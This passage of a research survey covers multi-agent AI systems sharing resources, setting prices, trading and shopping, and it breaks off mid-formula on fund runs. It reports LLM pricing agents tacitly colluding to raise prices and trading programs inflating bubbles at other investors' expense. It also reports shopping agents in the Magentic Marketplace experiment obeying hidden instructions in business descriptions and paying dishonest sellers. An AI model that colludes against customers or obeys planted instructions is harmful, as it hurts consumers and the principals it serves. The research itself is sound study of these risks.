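Each model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room, then adjusted it for the agent's disposition. If the probability was 80%, an agent that purely followed the forecast asked 80% of the time, while one that opposed it asked 20% of the time. In some experiments, the agents also learned, changing their dispositions as they gained or lost points.

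When capacity was below about half the number of agents, agents that made requests at random, with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), caused the least overload. A diverse set of models that learned did worse, and identical models that learned did worst, since all seven could drift towards the same behaviour. When capacity was above about half the number of agents, the ranking reversed, and the diverse learners hardly ever overloaded the system.

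The reversal follows from the number of requests. Diverse agents that could also sense one another's groupings usually split into three that followed the forecast, three that opposed it and one that acted on its own. They averaged around three or four requests, whatever the capacity. Three requests overload a system with two units of capacity, but even four fit easily within five. Random requests rise and fall with capacity, so their calculated overload rate stays between 26% and 36%. The diverse agents therefore did well when capacity was plentiful partly because they left some of it unused.

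When units were scarce, grouping reduced overload by limiting how many agents moved together. With two units available, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points. When units were plentiful, it made overload slightly worse. Johnson had programmed the agents to form groups by building up loyalty and defecting, so the experiment doesn't show that AI agents would form groups unprompted.

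Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging points should run identical, cheap software, whereas with five charging points they should have diverse models that learn. The advice for two charging points is weaker evidence against sophisticated agents than it seems, because the simple agents had the correct ratio of capacity to population built in and the sophisticated ones did not. Telling agents how often to request a charging point may matter more than which model they use.

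The paper also reports that some agents profit while the system fails. With one unit available, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in the group that followed the forecast won 84% of the time. Since there was room in only 8.5% of rounds, the agents can't have received anything in most of those wins. They scored points for correctly staying out, which would not help a car's owner whose battery was still empty.

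### Draining a shared energy reserve

Sharing a resource that replenishes itself is harder still, because taking too much today leaves less tomorrow. GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, first tested many language models on this problem. Groups of agents shared a fishery, pasture or river and could talk between rounds. Most groups exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

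Newer models still fail when supplies are tight. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, with four copies of the same model in each run. The agents played households that produce solar power by day and need electricity at night. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the shared reserve's future capacity, but no request to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

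Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and produced 7.25 kWh by day, so together they were 11 kWh short each night. They could draw on a shared reserve that held 60 kWh and started half full. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. An agent could also switch off some of its demand, and more expensive "fallback" power from the grid covered any remaining need.

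The researchers changed how fast the reserve refilled. When it could replace at least the 11 kWh that the agents needed, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh a night, the reserve fell below half its capacity within five to seven rounds. In 29 of 30 runs, the reserve was practically empty before the end of the 24 rounds, after an average of about 14 rounds for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT.

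The agents could have prevented this by each cutting their nightly use by about 0.46 kWh, less than 5%, if we ignore wear on the reserve. As a benchmark, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if a planner chose one policy for all four agents to maximise their combined service. Under that policy, the reserve stayed at or above half its capacity throughout.

Selfish agents could also have preserved the reserve. In a second calculation, each agent maximised only its own service, but counted future service as well as present service. When service in the next round counted for 95% as much as service now, the agents still had enough reason to save. At 90%, they drained the reserve much as the language models had. This difference compounds, so service ten rounds away counts for 60% of its present value at the first rate and 35% at the second. The models behaved as if they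 were impatient, though a poor grasp of how the reserve refills could also explain the experiment's results.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result self-defeating, because the agents used up the supply they would need later. The agents used more than 93% of the fallback power in the second half of the runs. It is less certain whether they lost overall within 24 rounds. To preserve the reserve, they would have had to switch off about 44 kWh of demand, which is equivalent to 22 kWh of fallback power in the study's scoring. Gemini agents used 40 kWh of fallback power and Grok agents used 28 kWh, so both did worse than if they had preserved the reserve. GPT agents used 17 kWh, so whether they also did worse depends on how much demand they switched off. All three groups would have faced heavy losses if the runs had continued.

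In a real neighbourhood, the households would be the human participants and would pay for the fallback power. The owners of the company selling it might gain, unless the power cost more to supply than it sold for.

### Five agents on one server

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharper conflict over a shared server. Five agents handle images, text, video, code and voice, and each asks for between 2 and 8 units of computing power per round. The server has 20 units, and if requests total more than that, it multiplies each one by (20/total)².

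Suppose five AI agents share a server with 20 units of capacity. If each asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one then asks for 8, the requests total 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 while each of the others gets only 2.8. An agent that cares only about its own share always does best by asking for 8. When all five do so, each gets 2, and half the server's capacity is wasted.

Huang and colleagues told the agents to do their own task well and to avoid triggering these cuts, and varied which goal came first. The cuts were smaller when the instructions put the system first or gave the goals no order than when they put the agent's own task first, but no version eliminated them. Some agents kept their requests high even after seeing reports of the damage. The test was small, with five rounds and three repetitions.

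Much of this loss comes from the server's rule. If the server had reduced every request in proportion, five requests for 8 would have given each agent 4, and no capacity would have been wasted. The harsher rule punished everyone for excessive requests but still left each agent better off asking for more, so it did not provide the deterrent an operator might want from such a rule.

Another of their experiments shows how easily a shared loss can be confused with an unfair division. Three agents each had a two-stage job to run on one processor, which offered 20 hours at a low price. The stages took six and four hours, so there was enough cheap time for two jobs. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When these moves were free, the first and third agents tended to help each other finish their jobs, leaving no cheap time for the second.

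Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, and it was one for the second agent. But if the agents had kept to the original order, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours, with too little time left at the lower price for anyone's second stage and too little money to pay the higher price. The alliance let two agents complete their jobs instead of none, so a rule aimed only at preventing alliances could have reduced the total benefit.

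### Charges, quotas and communication

Economists have long favoured charging drivers for the delay they cause. If the toll on the new link were worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time, 500 people would use it, the number that minimises total travel time. Those drivers would arrive in 45 minutes and pay the toll, and the rest would take 67.5 minutes. Everyone would be slightly worse off than before the link opened, when the trip took 65 minutes, unless the city returned the toll money. Shared equally among all drivers, the money would be worth 2.8 minutes each, enough to leave everyone slightly better off than before the link opened.

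Congestion charges also work in practice. When Stockholm tried one in 2006, traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth. An AI agent should respond to a price more reliably than a commuter, as long as its target includes what its principal pays.

The price has to suit the problem, though. In the processor queue, Huang and colleagues also tried charging $80 to move another agent forward. The fee weakened the alliance, but in the pattern they describe, only the first agent finished its job, compared with two when the move was free. The fee discouraged favours without giving the agents a better way to divide the cheap hours.

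Quotas are simpler. A limit of 4 units per agent would by definition end the overloads on the shared server, and taking turns would do the same for four agents sharing two units. These rules are less flexible, since an idle agent would hold a share that another could use. Letting agents trade unused shares would reduce that waste but would create another market for them to manipulate.

Communication appears to help language models, too. Piatti and colleagues found it critical in the GovSim groups that preserved their resource. The models in the energy experiment couldn't communicate, so their poor results don't show that newer models would fail if they could make agreements. The results also don't show that models have improved since GovSim, because the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

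Telling agents the limit is not enough to prevent overload. The commercial models in the bar experiment knew both N and C and still overloaded the system more often than random requests would have. An agent can't tell from a limit on the total whether it should be one of those that ask. Mori and Johnson suggest, but did not test, that a language model could choose a suitable probability or set priorities while a simple random procedure makes the individual requests.

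In the energy experiment, asking the models to reason for longer cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. All three still let the reserve fall below half.

These experiments deliberately leave out most of the controls that real operators use to manage demand. Cloud companies set quotas and sell reservations, electricity suppliers can charge more at busy times, and drivers can book some charging points in advance. An operator that sees every request can also refuse some of them before the system overloads. The overload rates in the experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a working grid or data centre would fail.

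They are more informative about settings where no operator sees all the requests, or where the rules reward taking too much. Johnson has in mind devices without a reliable connection, such as medical monitors from different manufacturers on one wireless channel. Even there, a hospital could assign each monitor its own time slot before switching it on, which would work without making the agents more cooperative or intelligent.

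## When pricing and bargaining agents fail their own owners

Agents that share a road or a server waste capacity when they fail to coordinate, whereas agents that set prices can cause harm by coordinating to raise them, which benefits their owners at customers' expense. The owners lose too only if the agents price even higher than a monopolist would, or buy and sell badly on their owners' behalf.

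### How pricing programs learn to punish price cuts

Economists test pricing software in a simple repeated market. Two firms sell similar products, and in each round both set a price without knowing what the other will charge. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a version from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. Each unit costs 1 to make, and a formula calculates each firm's sales from the two prices, as if there were 100 potential customers.

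If each firm thinks only about the current round, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The table shows the formula's results for one round. Consumer surplus is what the products are worth to customers minus what they pay.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
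| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 45.7 |

At the monopoly price, A can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 by undercutting B, and B has the same incentive. High prices therefore last only if a firm that cuts its price can expect to lose more later than it gained from the cut.

Calvano's programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face, such as the prices both firms charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as it gains experience. After each round it revises the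 cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit this round + d × highest estimate in the next row)

Here w is the weight of new experience, and d is the present value of one unit of profit in the next round.

The last term lets a program learn how a price cut affects what it earns in later rounds. Suppose A tries a cut and earns 41.2. In the next round, A is in the row where its own last price was low and B's was high. If B tends to respond with a cut, A earns little from there, and its estimates in that row fall. The next time A tries the cut, the formula carries the lower figure back to the cell for the cut. Eventually the value in that cell falls below the value for keeping the price high, and A stops cutting. Nobody has to program either program to punish the other. B can learn to retaliate by the same process, because it earns only 20.1 if it leaves its price at 1.92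 while A charges less.

A brief punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. If d is 0.95, charging the monopoly price forever is worth 675 to A. Undercutting once would be worth 682 if B ignored it, but only 672 if both firms then charged the competitive price for one round before returning to the monopoly price, and 661 if they did so for two rounds.

Fish and colleagues recount that Calvano's Q-learning programs, given enough time to learn, kept prices above the competitive level and responded to price cuts with punishments that faded over several rounds. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, and rivals can easily exploit it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out that the result also depends on how much the programs explore, how the market works and whether both firms use the same algorithm. They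 also paired seven other learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model can start setting prices without months of practice in the market. Fish and colleagues gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 rounds at a time. In each round, the agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise the owner's long-run profit. The researchers did not suggest colluding or retaliating, or reveal that the rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

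The economists tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A firm could therefore end up charging its customers more because of a harmless-looking sentence in the agent's instructions.

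To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, since a model's written reasons may not drive its choices. When a rival changed its price, the agents also tended to move theirs in the same direction, as the Q-learning programs did.

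The table shows that when both firms move from the competitive to the monopoly price, they gain about 23 a round between them and their customers lose about 39. The difference of about 16 is lost because some customers who would have bought at the lower price no longer buy. The outcome is wasteful, but the owners benefit, and their agents have done what they asked. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, so owners and customers should not expect better models to fix it.

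Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. In one set-up, the agent received the raw record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, and set one price per round. Two such agents kept prices high even when their products were identical. In the other set-up, the agent received a summary of its results every 25 rounds and assigned a probability to each possible price. A program then drew prices according to those probabilities until the next update. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, one could hold its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost.

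Sellers have a reason to adopt such agents, because the agents earned more than slower learning algorithms did. But if two rivals both adopt the set-up that leads to competitive prices, they pay for the models and lose their margins. Most of what the owners lose goes to their customers, as in ordinary competition, so some people still benefit.

Sellers can also limit competition without matching prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes experiments in which agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

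Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite research that found markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This finding doesn't establish that the programs colluded, because such firms may differ from others in many ways and AI can also raise markups by predicting demand better.

### Trading programs that exploit other investors

Trading programs can also learn to hold back from competing. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators receive private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so a cartel would trade more cautiously. Q-learning programs acting as speculators learned to do the same without agreeing or communicating.

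*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways the trading programs learned to collude. When there was little random trading in the market, the price showed whether somebody had traded too aggressively. The programs learned to hold back because a price beyond a certain threshold set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs held back because they had lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck. They then avoided such trades, even though the trades would have been profitable on average. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the programs did not collude.

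The case of artificial stupidity shows that an agent's mistakes do not always hurt its owner. Each program had learned something false about its market, and the owners as a group earned more as a result. Other investors were worse off because the market became less liquid and its prices carried less information.

Programs that plan ahead can do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators who trade alongside momentum investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from £100 to £110. The speculators buy together and push the price to £115, momentum investors then push it to £120, and the speculators sell to them. When the price settles at £110, an investor who bought at the peak has lost £10.

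Such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the speculators have little means of punishing anyone who left early. In the simulations, programs with a planning module overcame both problems by using price thresholds as triggers, again without communicating. They ended up creating and exploiting bubbles when momentum trading was strong. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) brought the work to a wider audience.

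The speculators' owners gain here too, at the expense of momentum investors. The scheme depends on those investors continuing to chase prices after losing money, and real investors might stop. Goldstein argues that such experiments are a credible guide to real markets because programs, unlike human subjects, do not know they are in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but a program trained in a different market may still learn something different, as Bichler and colleagues found with pricing agents. Goldstein also notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot easily check the result against real trading.

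### Prices above the monopoly level

In all these cases, somebody owns an agent that makes money. Owners start to lose as well once their agents push prices past the monopoly level. Take a product that costs nothing to make, with demand

P = 10 − Q

where Q is the number of units customers buy at price P.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
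| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

Profit peaks at 25, when the price is 5. At a price of 8, the sellers earn 16 and their customers' benefit falls from 12.5 to 2. Both sides would be better off at a price of 5, so this is a shared loss in the strict sense. The sellers could also earn 16 by charging 2, which would leave their customers 30 better off than at 8. But the owners are still 16 better off at 8 than they would be in a price war that drove the price to zero.

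The mistake lasts only if something keeps the sellers from correcting it. If two firms with identical products both charge 8 and split the customers equally, each earns 8. Either could cut its price to 5, win every customer and earn 25 until the other responded. An agent might not cut its price because it predicts a price war, or because it stopped experimenting before learning how sales respond to price. A badly designed rule could also push prices up regardless of profit, as when two booksellers' programs kept raising a price with no upper limit.

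There is little evidence that learning agents do this. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, instructions that stressed profitability sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level, but profits remained close to the maximum, as one would expect from a small overshoot. In the example above, raising the price from 5 to 5.5 lowers profit by only 1%, to 24.75, but lowers consumer surplus by 19%, to about 10.1. An owner might never notice such a small loss. The prompt also limited how far prices could rise by discouraging the agent from exceeding a ceiling of 2.34 times the monopoly price.

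### A simulated market for meals and repairs

Agents that shop for people can fail them more directly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

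The researchers scored each purchase by a simple rule:

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

A purchase counted as worth twice the average price of the items the customer wanted if it met every requirement, and as worth nothing otherwise. If the items cost $12 on average, a suitable meal is worth $24, and buying one for $10 leaves the customer $14 better off. A $10 meal at a restaurant without the requested seating counts as a $10 loss for the customer, although the restaurant still receives its $10.

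GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the agents automatically received the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the commercial models still served customers better than picking the cheapest suitable menu without checking the extras.

When the researchers increased the number of businesses in the search results from three to 100, total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They had set GPT-5 to use minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its choices.

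The agents also favoured whichever business replied first. Across the models, the first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, though it was about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors (60% against 13.3%). Taking the first of several equally good offers does a customer no harm, but customers lose out when a cheaper or more suitable offer arrives a moment later, and when businesses respond by spending money on speed instead of better food. That spending would cancel out much as it does in high-frequency trading, and a customer who will wait an hour for dinner gains nothing from getting an offer a second sooner.

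Some agents fell for false claims. The researchers had some businesses invent awards, warn of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. Hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send every payment to the dishonest business, which gained at the expense of customers and honest rivals.

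The weakest model, Qwen3-14b, made cruder mistakes, sometimes buying far too much and sometimes stopping before it paid. An abandoned purchase hurts both the customer, who goes without a meal worth more to them than its price, and the restaurant, which loses a profitable sale.

### Real shops and real belongings

In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as an agent by having it run a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave away discount codes and charged $3 for a drink that employees could take free from the fridge next door.

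Selling a cube below cost mostly moves money from the shop's owner to the buyer. Another mistake cost both sides. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Ignoring delivery, any price between $15 and $100 would have left both the customer and the shop better off, and together they missed a gain of $85.

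Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better. The company used newer models, gave the agent better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", which used computing power without generating any sales.

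In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised, haggled and agreed sales with one another without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

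The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference after the company accounted for the higher asking prices of participants who wanted hard bargaining.

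One side gets a better price at the other's expense, so the advantage would disappear if everyone upgraded to Opus. Users would then pay for stronger agents that mostly offset one another, like the two firms with their bidding systems. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which could reflect real gains from trade or deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

People represented by the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means fair to both sides, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had obtained for them. Some may have liked those items more, but they could not have told from their ratings that they were getting worse prices.

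The researchers reported no completed deal in any of these trials that clearly left both principals worse off. The clearest shared losses were sales that should have happened but didn't. Colleagues trading spare belongings, or simulated customers with a fixed list of needs, may also be easier to serve than people in ordinary markets, where the other side has more to gain from deceiving them.

### Mistakes and wrong targets

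Agents are more likely to make deals that hurt both sides when they are rewarded for the wrong thing. Suppose a lamp is worth 30 to its owner and 20 to a possible buyer, so no price would benefit both. If each agent is rewarded for closing deals, they might still agree on 25, and each person would lose 5. Both agents would have done what they were rewarded for, and better negotiators might close even more such deals.

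Researchers can test whether an agent is incompetent or pursuing a proxy objective by making it more capable while leaving its target unchanged. Its owner's losses should shrink if the agent was merely incompetent, but they may grow if it is pursuing a proxy, because a more capable agent finds more ways to raise its score that its owner wouldn't want.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to mistakes, since each customer's agent was instructed to maximise that customer's benefit. The improvement in Anthropic's shop suggests that its earlier failures also came from incompetence, but the model, tools and procedures all changed, so the trial doesn't show how much a better model would help by itself. The preference for the first offer looks harder to fix, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, chose the first offer every time in some tests. All these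 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The shop agent's generosity looks more like the result of a wrong goal. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent trained to please whoever is talking to it will tend to favour the customer over the owner, who is not in the conversation. Greater skill might help it estimate the cost of a refund, but would not necessarily make it give that cost enough weight. Anthropic did partly correct this bias by using firmer instructions to reduce unwise discounts.

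Sellers can also create a wrong target by learning what buying agents respond to. Anthropic warns that firms may start to optimise for AI agents' attention, as they have for human attention, without making people better off. For example, a restaurant could profit more from rewriting its description than from improving its cooking.

### Paying an intermediary for the benefit it brings

One proposed remedy is to change what the agent's operator is paid for. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that aligning an AI system with the organisation that runs it is not enough if that organisation's goals conflict with what people value. They favour, among other approaches, AI market intermediaries that promote what people find meaningful. Such an intermediary could buy on its users' behalf and charge a fee based on how much those users benefit, instead of taking a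 commission on each sale.

Suppose a woman wants to sleep better. The improvement from a $1,000 mattress would be worth $600 to her, and the improvement from a $40 blind would be worth $500. An agent on a 10% commission earns $100 if she buys the mattress and $4 if she buys the blind. An agent that earns 10% of her net benefit gets $46 for the blind and nothing for the mattress, because the mattress would leave her $400 worse off. The second agent also has no reason to sell her anything if nothing would help.

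It is hard to find out that the blind is worth $500 to her. Her choices are weak evidence because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, people's choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as what they value. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under bad conditions or without full information. But somebody must then decide which conditions are bad and how much information is enough, and they can't work that out from a record of her choices.

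Asking her if she is satisfied is also an unreliable way to measure benefit. The employees represented by Haiku were satisfied with worse prices. If the fee depended on how well she said she slept, the intermediary could earn more by persuading her that she slept well. Her answer would become another proxy objective, which a more persuasive agent would exploit more successfully.

Comparing groups of users would help where the benefit is easy to measure. Anthropic detected the price gap between its models because it assigned the models at random, and an intermediary could offer its service to some users a few months before others. An independent body could then compare the two groups' spending or hours of sleep, which would also show how much would have improved without the service. The comparison would be much harder for an education or a friendship, whose benefits may take years to appear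 and mean different things to different people.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent why people want things as well as what they choose. A system might learn, for example, that someone who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. That would give an intermediary a better description of its users' goals, but the intermediary would still need a way to show that it had met them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

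## Feedback loops in automated pricing and trading

A pricing agent that learns to avoid price wars still responds to what customers will pay, but simpler programs respond only to each other's prices. In 2011, two booksellers showed how far such programs can push a price. The same arithmetic helps explain why some market crashes die out while others keep growing.

### The $23 million book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen reported that two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Used copies started at $35.54, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post that repeats his figures.

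Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out the rules behind them. A seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Bordeebook then set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's, a ratio that Eisen gives in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. After each seller had adjusted once, both prices had risen by a factor of

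0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Loop gain is the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance each time it goes round. If the gain is above 1, the disturbance grows. At a gain of 1.2684, a book that starts at $100 costs about $127 after one round, $1,078 after ten and $23.4 million after 52.

*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Ten rounds at this loop gain would raise bordeebook's earlier price of $2,198,177.95 to within $50 of that peak. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's price. Because the cut had not changed the loop gain, the price rose again, reaching $237.19 by 23 April.

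Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin to cover its costs. But neither rule was based on what a reader would pay. A price ceiling in either program would have ended the spiral.

Nobody is known to have bought a copy at these prices. If nobody did, profnath missed a sale it could have made at an ordinary price, a reader who wanted a new copy went without, and no one gained. The loss would have been very small, because used copies were still available.

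### When a disturbance stops dying out

In financial markets, the loop usually acts on a change in price, not on the whole price. Suppose a share falls by 1%, and programs that limit their owners' losses respond by selling, which lowers the price by a further 0.5%. They sell again, and it falls by another 0.25%. The loop gain is 0.5, and the total fall approaches 2%. In general, a first fall grows to

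total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

where k is the loop gain. A gain of 0.8 multiplies the first fall by 5, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. If k reaches 1, the falls no longer shrink and the sum has no limit. In practice, something else has to stop the decline, such as new buyers or a halt in trading. The formula also shows why a market can seem safe for years. Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 makes little difference, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 triples the total fall.

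Several groups of agents can form a dangerous loop even if no group looks dangerous alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. An event might be a forced sale or a harmful action by an AI agent. With one group, the loop gain is the average number of new events each event directly triggers. A cascade eventually dies out if the gain is below 1, but may keep growing if it is above 1.

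With more groups, the effects go into a table with a row and a column for each group. Suppose each forced sale by a pension manager's agent triggers an average of 0.2 more by pension managers' agents and 0.9 by hedge funds' agents, and each forced sale by a hedge fund's agent triggers 0.2 more by hedge funds' agents and 0.9 by pension managers' agents. A regulator who watched only pension managers would find a gain of 0.2, but each sale triggers 1.1 others across both groups, which puts the system above the threshold of 1. For a table of any size, the threshold applies to its spectral radius, which measures how fast events grow over repeated rounds.

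Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to market data to others. Their work identifies the quantity that matters but doesn't show how close any real market is to the threshold.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering. On 30 September, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

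Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled share prices all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32pm, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth $4.1 billion in total. The firm used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If every contract it sold led to ten contracts of trading, the program, selling 9% of the previous minute's volume, would sell another 0.9 in the next minute, a loop gain of 0.9. At twelve contracts, the gain would be 1.08. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. In one 14-second period, high-frequency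 traders traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but bought only about 200 net.

Meanwhile, many other automated traders had paused because prices were moving so fast, which left even fewer buyers. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) describes how arbitragers, who trade on price differences between markets, carried the disruption from futures to other venues within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

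At 2.45pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes one firm as placing only sell orders. That firm kept selling until 2.51pm, several minutes into the recovery, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall, and the lack of buyers mattered at least as much.

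Chilton concluded there was no single culprit. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been active that day, pleaded guilty in 2016 to deceiving other traders with orders he meant to cancel. How much he contributed is still disputed.

The crash had winners as well as losers. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall, but the rest stood. Suppose an investor had told her broker to sell a $40 share automatically if its price dropped, and it sold for $20. If the price recovered to $39 by the evening, she had lost $19 and the buyer had gained $19. A crash like this moves money between people, often from those who cannot react in time to those who can. It also does some wider damage if investors become reluctant to trade, but it does not meet any of the definitions of an outcome that benefits no human participant.

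### Why investors run from a sound fund

A run on a fund can leave all its investors worse off. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, used a simple game to test whether AI investors would start a run.

Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them are active and must choose whether to redeem their share now for 1 or stay invested. The other 20 always stay. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to part with assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays eventually receives

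2s × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where s is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. When s is 0.6, the choice looks like this:

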